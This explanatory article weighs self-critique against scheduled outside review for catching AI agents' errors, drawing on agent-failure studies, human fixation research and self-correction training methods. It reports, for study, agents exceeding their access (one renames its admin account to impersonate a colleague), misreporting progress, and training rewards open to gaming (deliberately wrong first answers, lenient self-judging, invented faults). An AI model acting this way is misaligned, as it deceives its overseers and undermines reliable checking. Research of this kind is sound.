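# Scheduled external checks and self-critique as ways of catching AI agents' errors

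## Agents, critique passes and fixation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it may read a file, run a command or search the web, and the result is added to the text from which the model chooses its next step. Companies sell agents that write and repair software this way, and a single task can take dozens of steps or more. An early mistake that nobody notices can spoil everything that follows, so whoever builds an agent has to decide how to catch mistakes. One view is that a capable model can check its own work. Another is that something outside the model should impose a review at fixed points, and a third is that checks should be reserved for places where they are likely to help. The evidence comes partly from experiments on language models and partly from older research on people who held on to a wrong diagnosis.

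### How an agent works, and how its errors spread

Anthropic's documentation *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent that gathers context, takes action and verifies the result in a loop. If a user wants failing tests fixed, the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, controls what text the model sees, and determines when to interrupt the agent or accept its work as finished. The whole sequence of steps on one task is called a run or, in many papers, a trajectory. Some researchers, including Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the harness as part of the agent. Treating them separately makes it possible to ask whether the agent or the harness initiated a check.

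An early error spreads because the agent treats it as correct in later steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's directory failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the entire site in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program found no repository there.

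That run is an extreme case of a common pattern. Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failed runs by seven models, most of them from 2025. A language model drafted the labels, and two people settled each one. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the error that decided its outcome came at step 7. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared around step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7% of failures, was that the agent acted on a false assumption about the task or its surroundings that it had not verified. In the median run, the point after which no recovery followed came only one step after the decisive error, but in 239 runs the chance to recover lasted more than ten steps.

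Early errors are hard to find even after a run ends. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool that searches finished runs for the step where they went wrong. It found 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of errors near the middle. 81% of its wrong guesses were too late, by 14.5 steps on average, because a bad plan often leaves no trace until the agent acts on it.

The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple formula. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t*. Its success rate therefore falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs have gone wrong by step 69, and at 99.9%, by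 step 693. Real agents break both of the formula's assumptions, that steps are independent and that errors are never corrected.

An agent's earlier mistakes can make it more likely to err again. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then altered the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so it probably matters less for agents built on them, though a false premise can still mislead those agents.

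Agents do correct some of their own errors. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Good runs differ from bad ones largely in whether a correction comes in time.

### When a check happens, who decides on it, and who looks

A critique pass is a check of finished work for errors before the run continues or the result is accepted. In self-critique, the model that did the work reviews it, usually with the same text in its context. Reflection is self-critique that the model writes down and uses to guide its next steps or its next attempt. In self-consistency, the model produces several answers and the most common one is selected. A separate critic is a reviewer other than the working agent, with its own context, and may run on the same model or a different one.

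A critique pass's recovery rate is the share of failing runs that it rescues, and its harm rate is the share of successful runs that it makes fail.

When a check happens, who or what decides to hold it, and who reviews the work can each vary separately, though discussions of these checks often conflate them. For example, a coding agent that is about to report that it has finished may decide to run its tests again, or it may ask for a second opinion. Anthropic offers an "advisor", a second and typically stronger model that Claude can consult during a task, with timing that is "model-driven rather than rule-based".

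The harness can also trigger a check when the agent tries to finish. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested completion gates, which respond to that attempt with a message sending the agent back to check its own work. In the goal-based loops described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, an evaluator model tests the work against the user's stated condition each time Claude tries to stop.

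The timing is the same in all four cases. In the last two, the trigger for the check is the agent's attempt to finish, but the trigger source is outside the agent because a rule in the harness starts the check regardless of how the agent assesses its work.

| | The working agent reviews | Another reviewer looks |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent decides to check** | The agent reruns its own tests before finishing | The agent consults an advisor model |
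| **Something outside decides** | A completion gate sends the agent back to recheck its work | An evaluator model examines the work whenever the agent tries to stop |

"External check" can mean a check that the agent did not choose to run or one that another model carries out. A reminder that arrives after every file edit is external only in the first sense, because the agent still reviews its own work. An advisor model that the agent must choose to consult is external only in the second. An engineering post by Anthropic on long-running agents uses "external feedback" to mean the findings of a separate evaluator, not scheduled reminders. Test results come from outside the model, but when the agent picks the test and interprets the output, the check is external in neither sense.

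The table also leaves out differences of degree. The advisor receives the agent's full conversation and, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, has no tools of its own, so it cannot run the program it is advising on. Zhang and colleagues' critics started in a fresh context and could run commands on the finished work.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often coding agents check their work without prompting. After only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited a file did it run a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent may have good reason to finish several edits before testing them, so these low rates do not by themselves show neglect.

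### Fixation and garden paths

Agents sometimes persist in an error despite evidence of it in their observations. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two of its observations had shown evidence of the mistake.

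Accident researchers call this pattern fixation when it occurs in people. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, define it as a failure to revise an assessment or course of action "in the face of opportunities to revise". They drew on studies of medicine, aviation and nuclear power, where operators must often act on a diagnosis before all the evidence is in. An error counts as fixation only if the wrong judgement persisted over time, cues that could have started a revision were available or potentially available, and the immediate context biased the person's mindset so that they interpreted new information in light of the old assessment.

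The requirement of cues helps distinguish fixation from ignorance. Someone who lacks the knowledge to interpret a warning is not fixated, and a fixated person often finds the right answer obvious once someone else points it out. The first assessment tends to fit the partial information available at the time and goes wrong only because the person doesn't revise it as the evidence changes. Woods and Cook see a trade-off, because a person who reconsiders at every new signal never forms a coherent picture of the situation.

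Garden path problems make fixation more likely. The early cues strongly favour a plausible wrong answer, while, in a phrase that Woods and Cook quote from Johnson and colleagues, "later, usually weaker cues suggest answers that are correct". The person goes wrong by applying a habit that usually works to a case it does not fit. The misplaced website was a problem of this kind. On a command line, silence after a change of directory normally does mean success. The next cue was weak. At step 6, a command that normally prints the name of the current branch also printed nothing, and the agent carried on.

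How far fixation applies to agents is partly an empirical question. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. In most of these, no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that failed and successful runs received error signals about equally often. The agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

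These figures fit the first two parts of the definition, persistence and missed cues. They are weaker evidence for the third, because a log does not show why an agent missed a cue. Some failures clearly have causes other than fixation, and Zhao and colleagues attribute 24% to missing knowledge.

Hindsight is another reason to discount the 72%. Woods and Cook warn that a cue looks far more telling to a judge who knows how things ended. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a language model annotated runs from a collection of failures, and no human has yet checked a sample of its labels. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the harder task of judging without knowing the outcome. They showed it only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The model identified at most 28.8% of the runs that were. Many "opportunities to revise" are probably much harder to notice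 in the middle of a run than at its end. Woods and Cook note that, in people, breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh point of view.

### A pattern that passed its own tests

The small programming task regex-log illustrates these distinctions. The agent must write a regular expression, a formal pattern for finding text, that extracts dates from log lines that contain an IP address, such as 192.168.1.1. Zhang and colleagues reproduce several attempts by MiniMax-M2.5, a coding model.

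In the run without any added check, the agent wrote a pattern that looked for an address, then any stretch of characters, then a date. It tested the pattern on lines it had made up, and 32 of 33 gave the expected result. The agent reasonably decided that the remaining expectation, about whether a space may come before an address, was mistaken. After more tests and further corrections of this kind, it reached 39 out of 39 and declared the task done, but the benchmark's grader failed it. In the test lines that Zhang and colleagues reprint from this run, the address always comes before the date. The pattern assumed the same order, so adding more tests like these could not expose that assumption.

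In another run, the agent again tested its pattern and said it worked. This time the harness passed the result to a critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which saw the task and the agent's changes but not its reasoning. The critic could run its own tests in the same workspace but was not allowed to change the work. It tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The critic marked seven of its eight checks as met, withheld approval, and told the agent that the pattern had failed because the date came before the address.

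The repair took several attempts. The agent tried a lookahead, a condition that scans ahead for an address without using up any of the line, so that the date could come before or after the address. Its first version still found nothing in the critic's example. The agent then tested the lookahead separately and saw that it was not matching. About ten turns later, it saved a version that found the critic's date and four others, and the grader passed it.

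In the table's terms, the agent both chose and carried out its own tests. The critic's review was external in both respects, because the harness triggered it and another model carried it out.

A third run complicates the lesson, because MiniMax-M2.5 found its own error without a critic after a completion gate prompted it to check. When the agent announced that it had finished, the harness replied that an automated verification pass had found the task incomplete. No such pass had taken place; the harness sends that message whatever the state of the work. The agent ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, and then tried a line with the date first. When that test failed, the agent noticed that the task only required the address to be somewhere on the line, and it repaired the pattern.

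So the model knew enough to find its mistake, which makes the first run closer to fixation than to ignorance. The case is mild, because the only cue was the wording of the task and no test result had yet contradicted the pattern. The assumption may have come from the many server logs that put the address first.

Zhang and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, and single runs of one model cannot show which kind of check works better. In their full comparison, however, separate critics improved results more consistently than completion gates did. Both of the repaired runs had an outside trigger. An experiment to measure what a separate reviewer adds has to compare it with self-checking triggered at the same moment and by the same rule.

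## The case for letting the model check itself

In the regex-log example, MiniMax-M2.5 found the fault in its pattern without a reviewer, after a message prompted it to look again. People who trust a model's own checking expect this to be common because they think a capable model often has the knowledge to find its mistake and only has to use it. They give four reasons for relying on the working model: judging an answer can be easier than producing one, the model that did the work has more context than any reviewer, its checks take little enough compute to run at any step, and training can improve its checking.

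### Why a model might be its own best critic

The argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes from the theory of computation. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not it can find one quickly. Jang (2023), in *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?*, applied the idea to language models soon after GPT-4 came out. When asked for a poem that does not rhyme, GPT-4 wrote one that did. When asked whether the poem met the assignment, it answered that it did not and wrote a better one, though a few rhymes remained. GPT-3.5 answered that its own rhyming poem met the assignment. Jang concluded from examples like these that models can criticise answers better than they can write them.

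Jang called the evidence anecdotal, and one of the examples shows that a model can identify an error without fixing it. In an altered version of the classic river-crossing puzzle, the lion could not stay alone with either the goat or the cabbage, so it had to cross first. GPT-4 took the goat first, as in the original puzzle. When questioned, it correctly identified that it had answered the wrong puzzle, but its new solution also took the goat first.

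The comparison with sudoku also assumes that the solver has the complete rules. An agent usually doesn't see the test that its work must pass, so it has to invent one. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 command-line tasks that an agent built on the model Kimi K3 failed, and identifies the main bottleneck as the agent's reliance on evidence it had made itself for its final check. In *DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to get published research code running, GPT-5.3-Codex stopped of its own accord in 12 failed runs. In all 12 it had run a meaningful check, but the check was weaker than the grader's, looked at the wrong thing or missed a requirement. Judging work is easier than producing it once somebody has settled what counts as right, but settling that can be the hard part of an agent's task.

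An agent checking its own work has context that an outside reviewer lacks. It has seen every file it opened, every command that failed and every option it rejected. A reviewer who sees only the result has to reconstruct all this or do without it. But a long context may also lead a model to check its work less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same olympiad problems on their own and after a long stretch of Shakespeare. With the added text, Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens (word fragments) to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a related model, most of the shortening came after the first candidate answer, where double-checking normally happens. When the researchers cut off the end of a reasoning trace and let the model continue, it stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without the extra text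 and 46% of the time with it. An agent's own history is more relevant to its task than Shakespeare is to an olympiad problem, so the effect on real runs may be smaller.

Low cost is the most practical of the four reasons. Jang estimated that self-critique might double the number of queries. The same model can write, criticise and revise, so nobody has to set up and brief a second system. The model can also pause partway through its reasoning, at a point where no check would have been scheduled.

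### Where the signal comes from

Self-checking requires a signal that the model was wrong, and in the best-known methods that signal sometimes comes from outside the model.

Self-Refine, a method from March 2023, prompts one model to write a draft, then to give feedback on it, then to rewrite it using that feedback. The last two steps repeat until the feedback identifies nothing more to fix or the attempts run out. The method needs no training and no second model. Because the only feedback is the model's own assessment of its draft, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey that sorts such methods by the source of their feedback, classes Self-Refine as intrinsic. Its inventors tested it on seven tasks, including rewriting reviews, inventing acronyms and improving code. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement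 Learning*, object that the first drafts came from weak prompts. A better initial prompt might have produced some of the same improvement.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds self-critique between attempts at a task, using an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor makes an attempt, and the evaluator scores it, often only as success or failure. The self-reflection model reads the score and the full record of the attempt, then writes a note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The actor gets this note at the start of its next attempt, and the loop continues until the evaluator accepts the result. The memory holds only the last one to three notes.

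In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk, tried to use a lamp that was not there, and failed. The note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first. The next attempt succeeded.

The evaluator differed from task to task:

| Task | What signalled a failure | Where the signal came from | Result |
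|---|---|---|---|
| Household simulation (AlfWorld) | A hand-written rule: the same action with the same response more than three times, or more than 30 actions | People wrote the rule; the simulation reported completed tasks | 130 of 134 tasks solved over repeated trials |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotPotQA) | Comparison with the correct answer | Outside: an answer key | Accuracy up by 20 percentage points |
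| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | Up to six tests that the model wrote and the computer ran | Mixed: the model's tests, real execution | 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone |

The HotPotQA result is weak evidence about self-checking, because an agent at work has no answer key. The programming result is more relevant, and Shinn and colleagues removed parts of that method to see which mattered. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with both tests and reflection, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Without test results, the model could not tell whether its program was already right, and it damaged working code. The model wrote the tests itself, so their quality depended on how well it understood the task. On another set of Python problems, where Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, 16% of the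 programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

Self-consistency checks a model's answer without asking the model to criticise anything. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the reasoning varied. They then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. In one of their questions, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The model's most likely line of reasoning left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled lines gave 25, which is correct. If three of five samples gave 25 and two gave 40, the vote would choose 25, but the narrow margin would be a reason to doubt it.

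The vote works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most samples are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over four wrong answers. One sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote among 40 independent samples is right well over 90% of the time. If a wrong answer is the most common, more samples make it more likely to win. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Accuracy also tended to be higher when more samples agreed, so a split vote is a sign, available without outside help, that the model may be wrong.

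This signal does come from the model itself. But voting needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Forty versions of a website will all differ, so counting them can't show which one works.

### Training a model to correct itself

These methods all use a model without further training. By 2024 several experiments had found that simply asking a model to reconsider could make its answers worse, and researchers turned to training. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had this problem. It solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after being told there might be an error.

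Kumar and colleagues tried to improve self-correction by training a model to imitate examples of good corrections. When they trained it on its own successful corrections, accuracy still fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. When they instead trained it on wrong answers paired with right ones from other attempts, accuracy rose by 1.8 points between the first attempt and the second. After they added examples in which a correct answer stays unchanged, the model trained on pairs stopped correcting its answers altogether.

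They found two causes. One is distribution shift. The examples contain the old model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones, so during training it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The other is behaviour collapse. A model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then barely changing it, so it never learns to correct its answers.

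Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces fresh attempts and earns a reward for right ones, deals with the shift but not with the collapse. The method that Kumar and colleagues devised, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In Stage I, the reward depends on the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would have written. The model can hardly raise its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

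bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds α to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α. When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one gives a total of 1 + α, which is more than the 2 for being right twice. That could in principle teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

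After SCoRe training, the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Training cut the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones from about 30% to about 2%, but raised the share of wrong answers it fixed only from 9.5% to 14.5%. So in mathematics the model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. It learned more about repair in programming, where its accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts and it fixed wrong first answers on 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9% before training. With 32 solutions per problem, voting alone added 7.4 points to accuracy, while voting and using half of the solutions for corrections added 10.5.

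SCoRe's reward works only for answers that a program can check. A proof has no final number to compare, and even when a problem does, bad reasoning can produce the right one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge proofs, including its own. Before this training, their proof-writing model tended to label its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

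Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs. But it could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. A second judge, the meta-verifier, therefore checked whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. After its judgement was added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself.

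The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. Its reward, provided that it kept to the required format, was

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score that the model gave itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A perfect proof that the model recognises as perfect earns 1. Honesty about a failure therefore pays a little, and mending the failure before handing in the proof pays much more.

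The finished model can revise a proof until it gives itself full marks or runs out of attempts. With a much larger search, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the proofs. One model wrote and checked all the proofs in that search, which is the best evidence so far that a model can judge its own work strictly. This took a lot of checking, as each problem began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. The model's marking standard originally came from human experts, who supplied the first scores for training, although automatic labelling had replaced them by the last two rounds.

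Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested whether learning to judge answers also helps a model solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, they trained small Qwen models only to say whether their own answers were right. On six mathematics tests, these models solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the largest used about a quarter as much text. Training on solving did not reliably improve judging. When the models judged another model's solutions, training on solving raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training on judging raised it to 62.3%. The middle-sized model got worse at judging as it learned to solve. The largest gained 4.4 points from training on solving and 5.0 from training on judging, so the gap may be narrower in bigger models.

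Training a model to judge its own work can go wrong if its verdicts also decide its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model can then raise its score by becoming a more lenient judge. Mixing in examples with known verdicts helps keep its standard steady but does not remove the incentive to be lenient.

### How much current models check themselves

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, now check themselves without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the reasoning steps of four open models from 2025 on mathematics problems. In a large share of the steps, often a third or more, the models commented on their own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these comments rechecked an earlier result, and most of these rechecks only confirmed it.

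More capable coding agents seem to check their own work more often. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) records whether agents ran the demonstration program they had just written. Claude Sonnet did so in every trial and Gemini Flash in none, and the rate fell steadily from the strongest model to the weakest.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents check their own work. They took runs by ten agents on command-line tasks and had language models mark the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on it to see whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it.

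The agents went on to check their solution in 99.5% of runs, which is compatible with the low rates of checking that Zhang and colleagues found after individual edits. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. This is strong support for self-checking, although some of the "complete" solutions may have been drafts that the agent would have improved anyway. When an agent's check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time.

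The agents' checks of their own work were least reliable when they passed a solution, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. The checks caught 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they caught. All ten agents ran in the same harness, which Luo and colleagues note may have affected their behavior.

### What should happen as models improve

If this view is right, outside review should add less with each generation of models, because better models make fewer mistakes and should catch more of those they make. Shinn and colleagues expected Reflexion to improve as models did. In 2023, GPT-4 gained 11 points from it on HumanEval, while a small open model gained nothing. Luo and colleagues found a similar spread in repair, with the weakest agent fixing 24% of the errors it had detected and the strongest fixing 76%. Detection rates varied less, from 49%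 to 72%.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this more directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code from the earlier ones. Hidden tests graded the work on every request, and the agent did not see the results. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the chains and the newer Opus 5.5 completed 67%, so the newer model left fewer errors for a reviewer to find.

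Cuadron and Gupta then told agents, after a failed request, only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repair. With this message, the share of failed tests repaired by the next request rose from 30% to 60% for Opus 5.5, from 26% to 43% for Opus 5, and from 19% to 38% for Claude Fable 5, which completed fewer chains. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, repaired the most without the message, which fits the view that better models depend less on outside help. But it also gained the most from the message, whereas that view predicts it would gain the least.

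Defenders of self-checking can fairly reply that the message was always true, which no real reviewer can guarantee, and that it also gave the agent a reason and an opportunity to look again. Nobody asked the uninformed agents to recheck their work, so some of the difference may come from the prompt to recheck rather than from the verdict.

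## The case for outside review at fixed points

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents repaired more of their failures when they received an outside message that something was wrong. Supporters of outside review would expect this, because they think an agent that has settled on a mistake will not ask for a check when it most needs one. They conclude that something other than the agent has to impose the check, and that preferably someone else should carry it out.

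### The argument step by step

People mostly decide to check their work when something seems wrong. A person fixated on a mistaken reading of the situation takes signs of the error for noise, or even for confirmation, and so sees no reason to check. The decision to check should therefore not rest with whoever may be fixated. A check set to run at a fixed time, after a fixed number of steps, or whenever the work is declared finished will happen however confident the worker is.

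The argument so far supports an outside trigger for reviews but has no bearing on who should do them. The case for an outside reviewer needs another premise, that an agent's old assessment of its work also shapes what it sees when it is made to review that work. If so, a fixated agent that rereads its work on command will approve it again, and someone who does not hold that assessment has to do the review.

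That premise does not always hold. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, found the fault in its date pattern after only an automatic message. Such a message might have been less help to the agent that built a website in the wrong directory. A reminder at step 10 would have worked only if the agent had thought to check which directory it was in, whereas a reviewer who opened the repository would have found no website there.

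### Who catches a wrong diagnosis

The best-known evidence for an outside reviewer comes from nuclear control rooms. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, researchers watched crews handle emergencies in full-scale simulators, and David Woods analysed 99 of these emergencies. The psychologist James Reason reports in *Human Error* (1990) that crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses of the plant's state. The misdiagnoses were discovered only when someone new to the situation arrived.

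*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a later synthesis of studies which also covered real emergencies, reported a weaker result. Corrections of wrong assessments came primarily from other crew members with a fresh point of view. So the outsider could be a colleague from the same control room. Such colleagues seem to have been able to correct the errors because they had not formed the diagnosis themselves.

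Woods and Cook cite Three Mile Island as an accident in which the operators seem to have been fixated. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining coolant, but the operators believed the system held too much water. More than two hours later, a supervisor who had just arrived had the line shut off.

None of these studies tested reviewers by assigning newcomers to some crews but not others, and a count of corrected errors leaves out newcomers who looked at the same instruments and accepted the crew's explanation. The findings also concern who noticed the error, not when anyone was told to look. Woods and Cook suggest three remedies for fixation, none of which is a timed check: arranging for a fresh point of view, giving a person or group the job of criticising the others' assessments, and improving the displays that show the state of the plant, because poor feedback often plays a part.

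Outside the control room, people do somewhat better at catching their own wrong ideas. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) summarises several older studies. In one, 16 people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They caught 87% of their errors of execution and 52% of their errors in choosing a method. In another, 16 people searched a database under two conditions. In one condition they missed 32% of their errors of understanding and 5% of their slips, but in the other they missed 18% and 16%. Wrong ideas are often harder to catch than slips, but how much harder depends on the task. A statistics problem may produce an absurd number that alerts the solver, while control room instruments can go on giving readings that fit a wrong diagnosis.

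A 1962 hospital study, which Alexander also describes, shows what can happen when work gives no such feedback. An observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. The nurses updated patients' records from medication cards, and nobody checked the records against the doctors' original orders. The nurses may have had no cue to miss, so this was not fixation in the strict sense, but it shows how much a reviewer can gain from comparing the work with a separate record.

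Alexander's own study used flight crews' reports of in-flight incidents. Most of the reported errors were lapses, where someone failed to do something required, or mistakes, where the intention itself was wrong. Most of these came to light because air traffic control stepped in. Controllers track the aircraft on their own radar, so their evidence does not depend on what the crew believes. But the reports make crews look more dependent on controllers than they are. They contained few slips, probably because pilots correct most slips before there is anything to report, and the same may be true of many lapses.

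Alexander found that most lapses came to light incidentally, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. This supports the outside trigger more directly than anything from the control rooms. A forgotten action usually produces no event that would make a pilot suspicious, so a check made regardless of suspicion is a good way to find it. In the statistics study, checks that people made without any suspicion caught only 2% of their errors of execution and 5% of their errors of method. But those people chose when to make such checks, so the low figures may mean only that they seldom made them.

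In aviation radio communication, a pilot repeats every clearance, and the controller listens for differences from the original. Because this happens every time, it can catch misunderstandings the pilot does not suspect. *Behind Human Error* describes such cross-checks as robust, although miscommunication still contributes to some accidents.

### Checklists and cockpit gates

Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested checklists in a randomised trial, *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*. They put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for some emergencies, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

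This large effect is relevant to only part of the argument. The list came from outside, but the team treating the patient read it and acted on it. The list also set out established steps for a recognised emergency, so it protects against forgetting them. A team that has mistaken one emergency for another may still follow the steps for the wrong one.

Routine use is a harder test of checklists than an emergency in a simulator. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) observed 60 ordinary airline flights from the cockpit and recorded about 900 deviations from procedure, roughly 200 in checklist use and 400 in monitoring. Some pilots answered a checklist item without looking at the control it referred to, or went through the list from memory.

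Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives a plausible explanation. People doing well-practised tasks perceive things less precisely and sometimes accept a crude match to what they expect. An inspector is more likely to miss a defect when tired, hurried, preoccupied or not expecting one in that place. A pilot who has read the same list on thousands of flights has nearly always found the switch where it should be. So doing a check regularly ensures that it happens, but can also make people look less carefully.

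In one accident, a DC-9 landed with its wheels up because the crew had not switched the hydraulic pumps to high, so the landing gear had not come down. They failed to notice because they were busy with an unstabilised approach, a descent outside the limits for a safe landing.

Airlines also use a fixed check during landing. By a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach counts as unstable and the crew must break it off. The check happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and its limits leave little to interpret. Yet crews break off only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017).

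Fixation probably explains only some of these cases. Many crews must know that they are outside the limits and judge that they can still land. They are usually right, and each uneventful landing makes the rule look too strict. An outside trigger can therefore fail because the crew sees nothing wrong or because it sees the problem and carries on. Either way, the decision is left to people who have already committed themselves to landing. Outside review therefore has to establish who has the authority to stop the work, which the argument from fixation leaves open.

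### Giving the same model outside evidence

A language model can also review its work using evidence it did not have when it wrote the original. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested a method in which a model must use a tool before it criticises and corrects its own answer. For a factual question, the model writes a search query, and the software returns up to 400 characters from the top web page. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a short program, and a Python interpreter returns its result or an error message. The model then uses this material to write a critique and revise its answer. The cycle repeats up to three times for factual questions and four for mathematics, ending early if the answer stops changing.

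The software imposes the check on every answer, so the trigger is external, but the reviewer is the model that made the error. Gou and colleagues also ran the method without the tool. For factual questions, the model then had to generate the evidence itself. The timing and the reviewer stayed the same, so the comparison isolates what the outside evidence adds. These are the results for the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023:

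| Task | First answer | After critique without the tool | After critique with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (AmbigNQ), exact matches | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), exact matches | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K), correct | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Problems about tables (TabMWP), correct | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
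| Text continuation, probability of a toxic result | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

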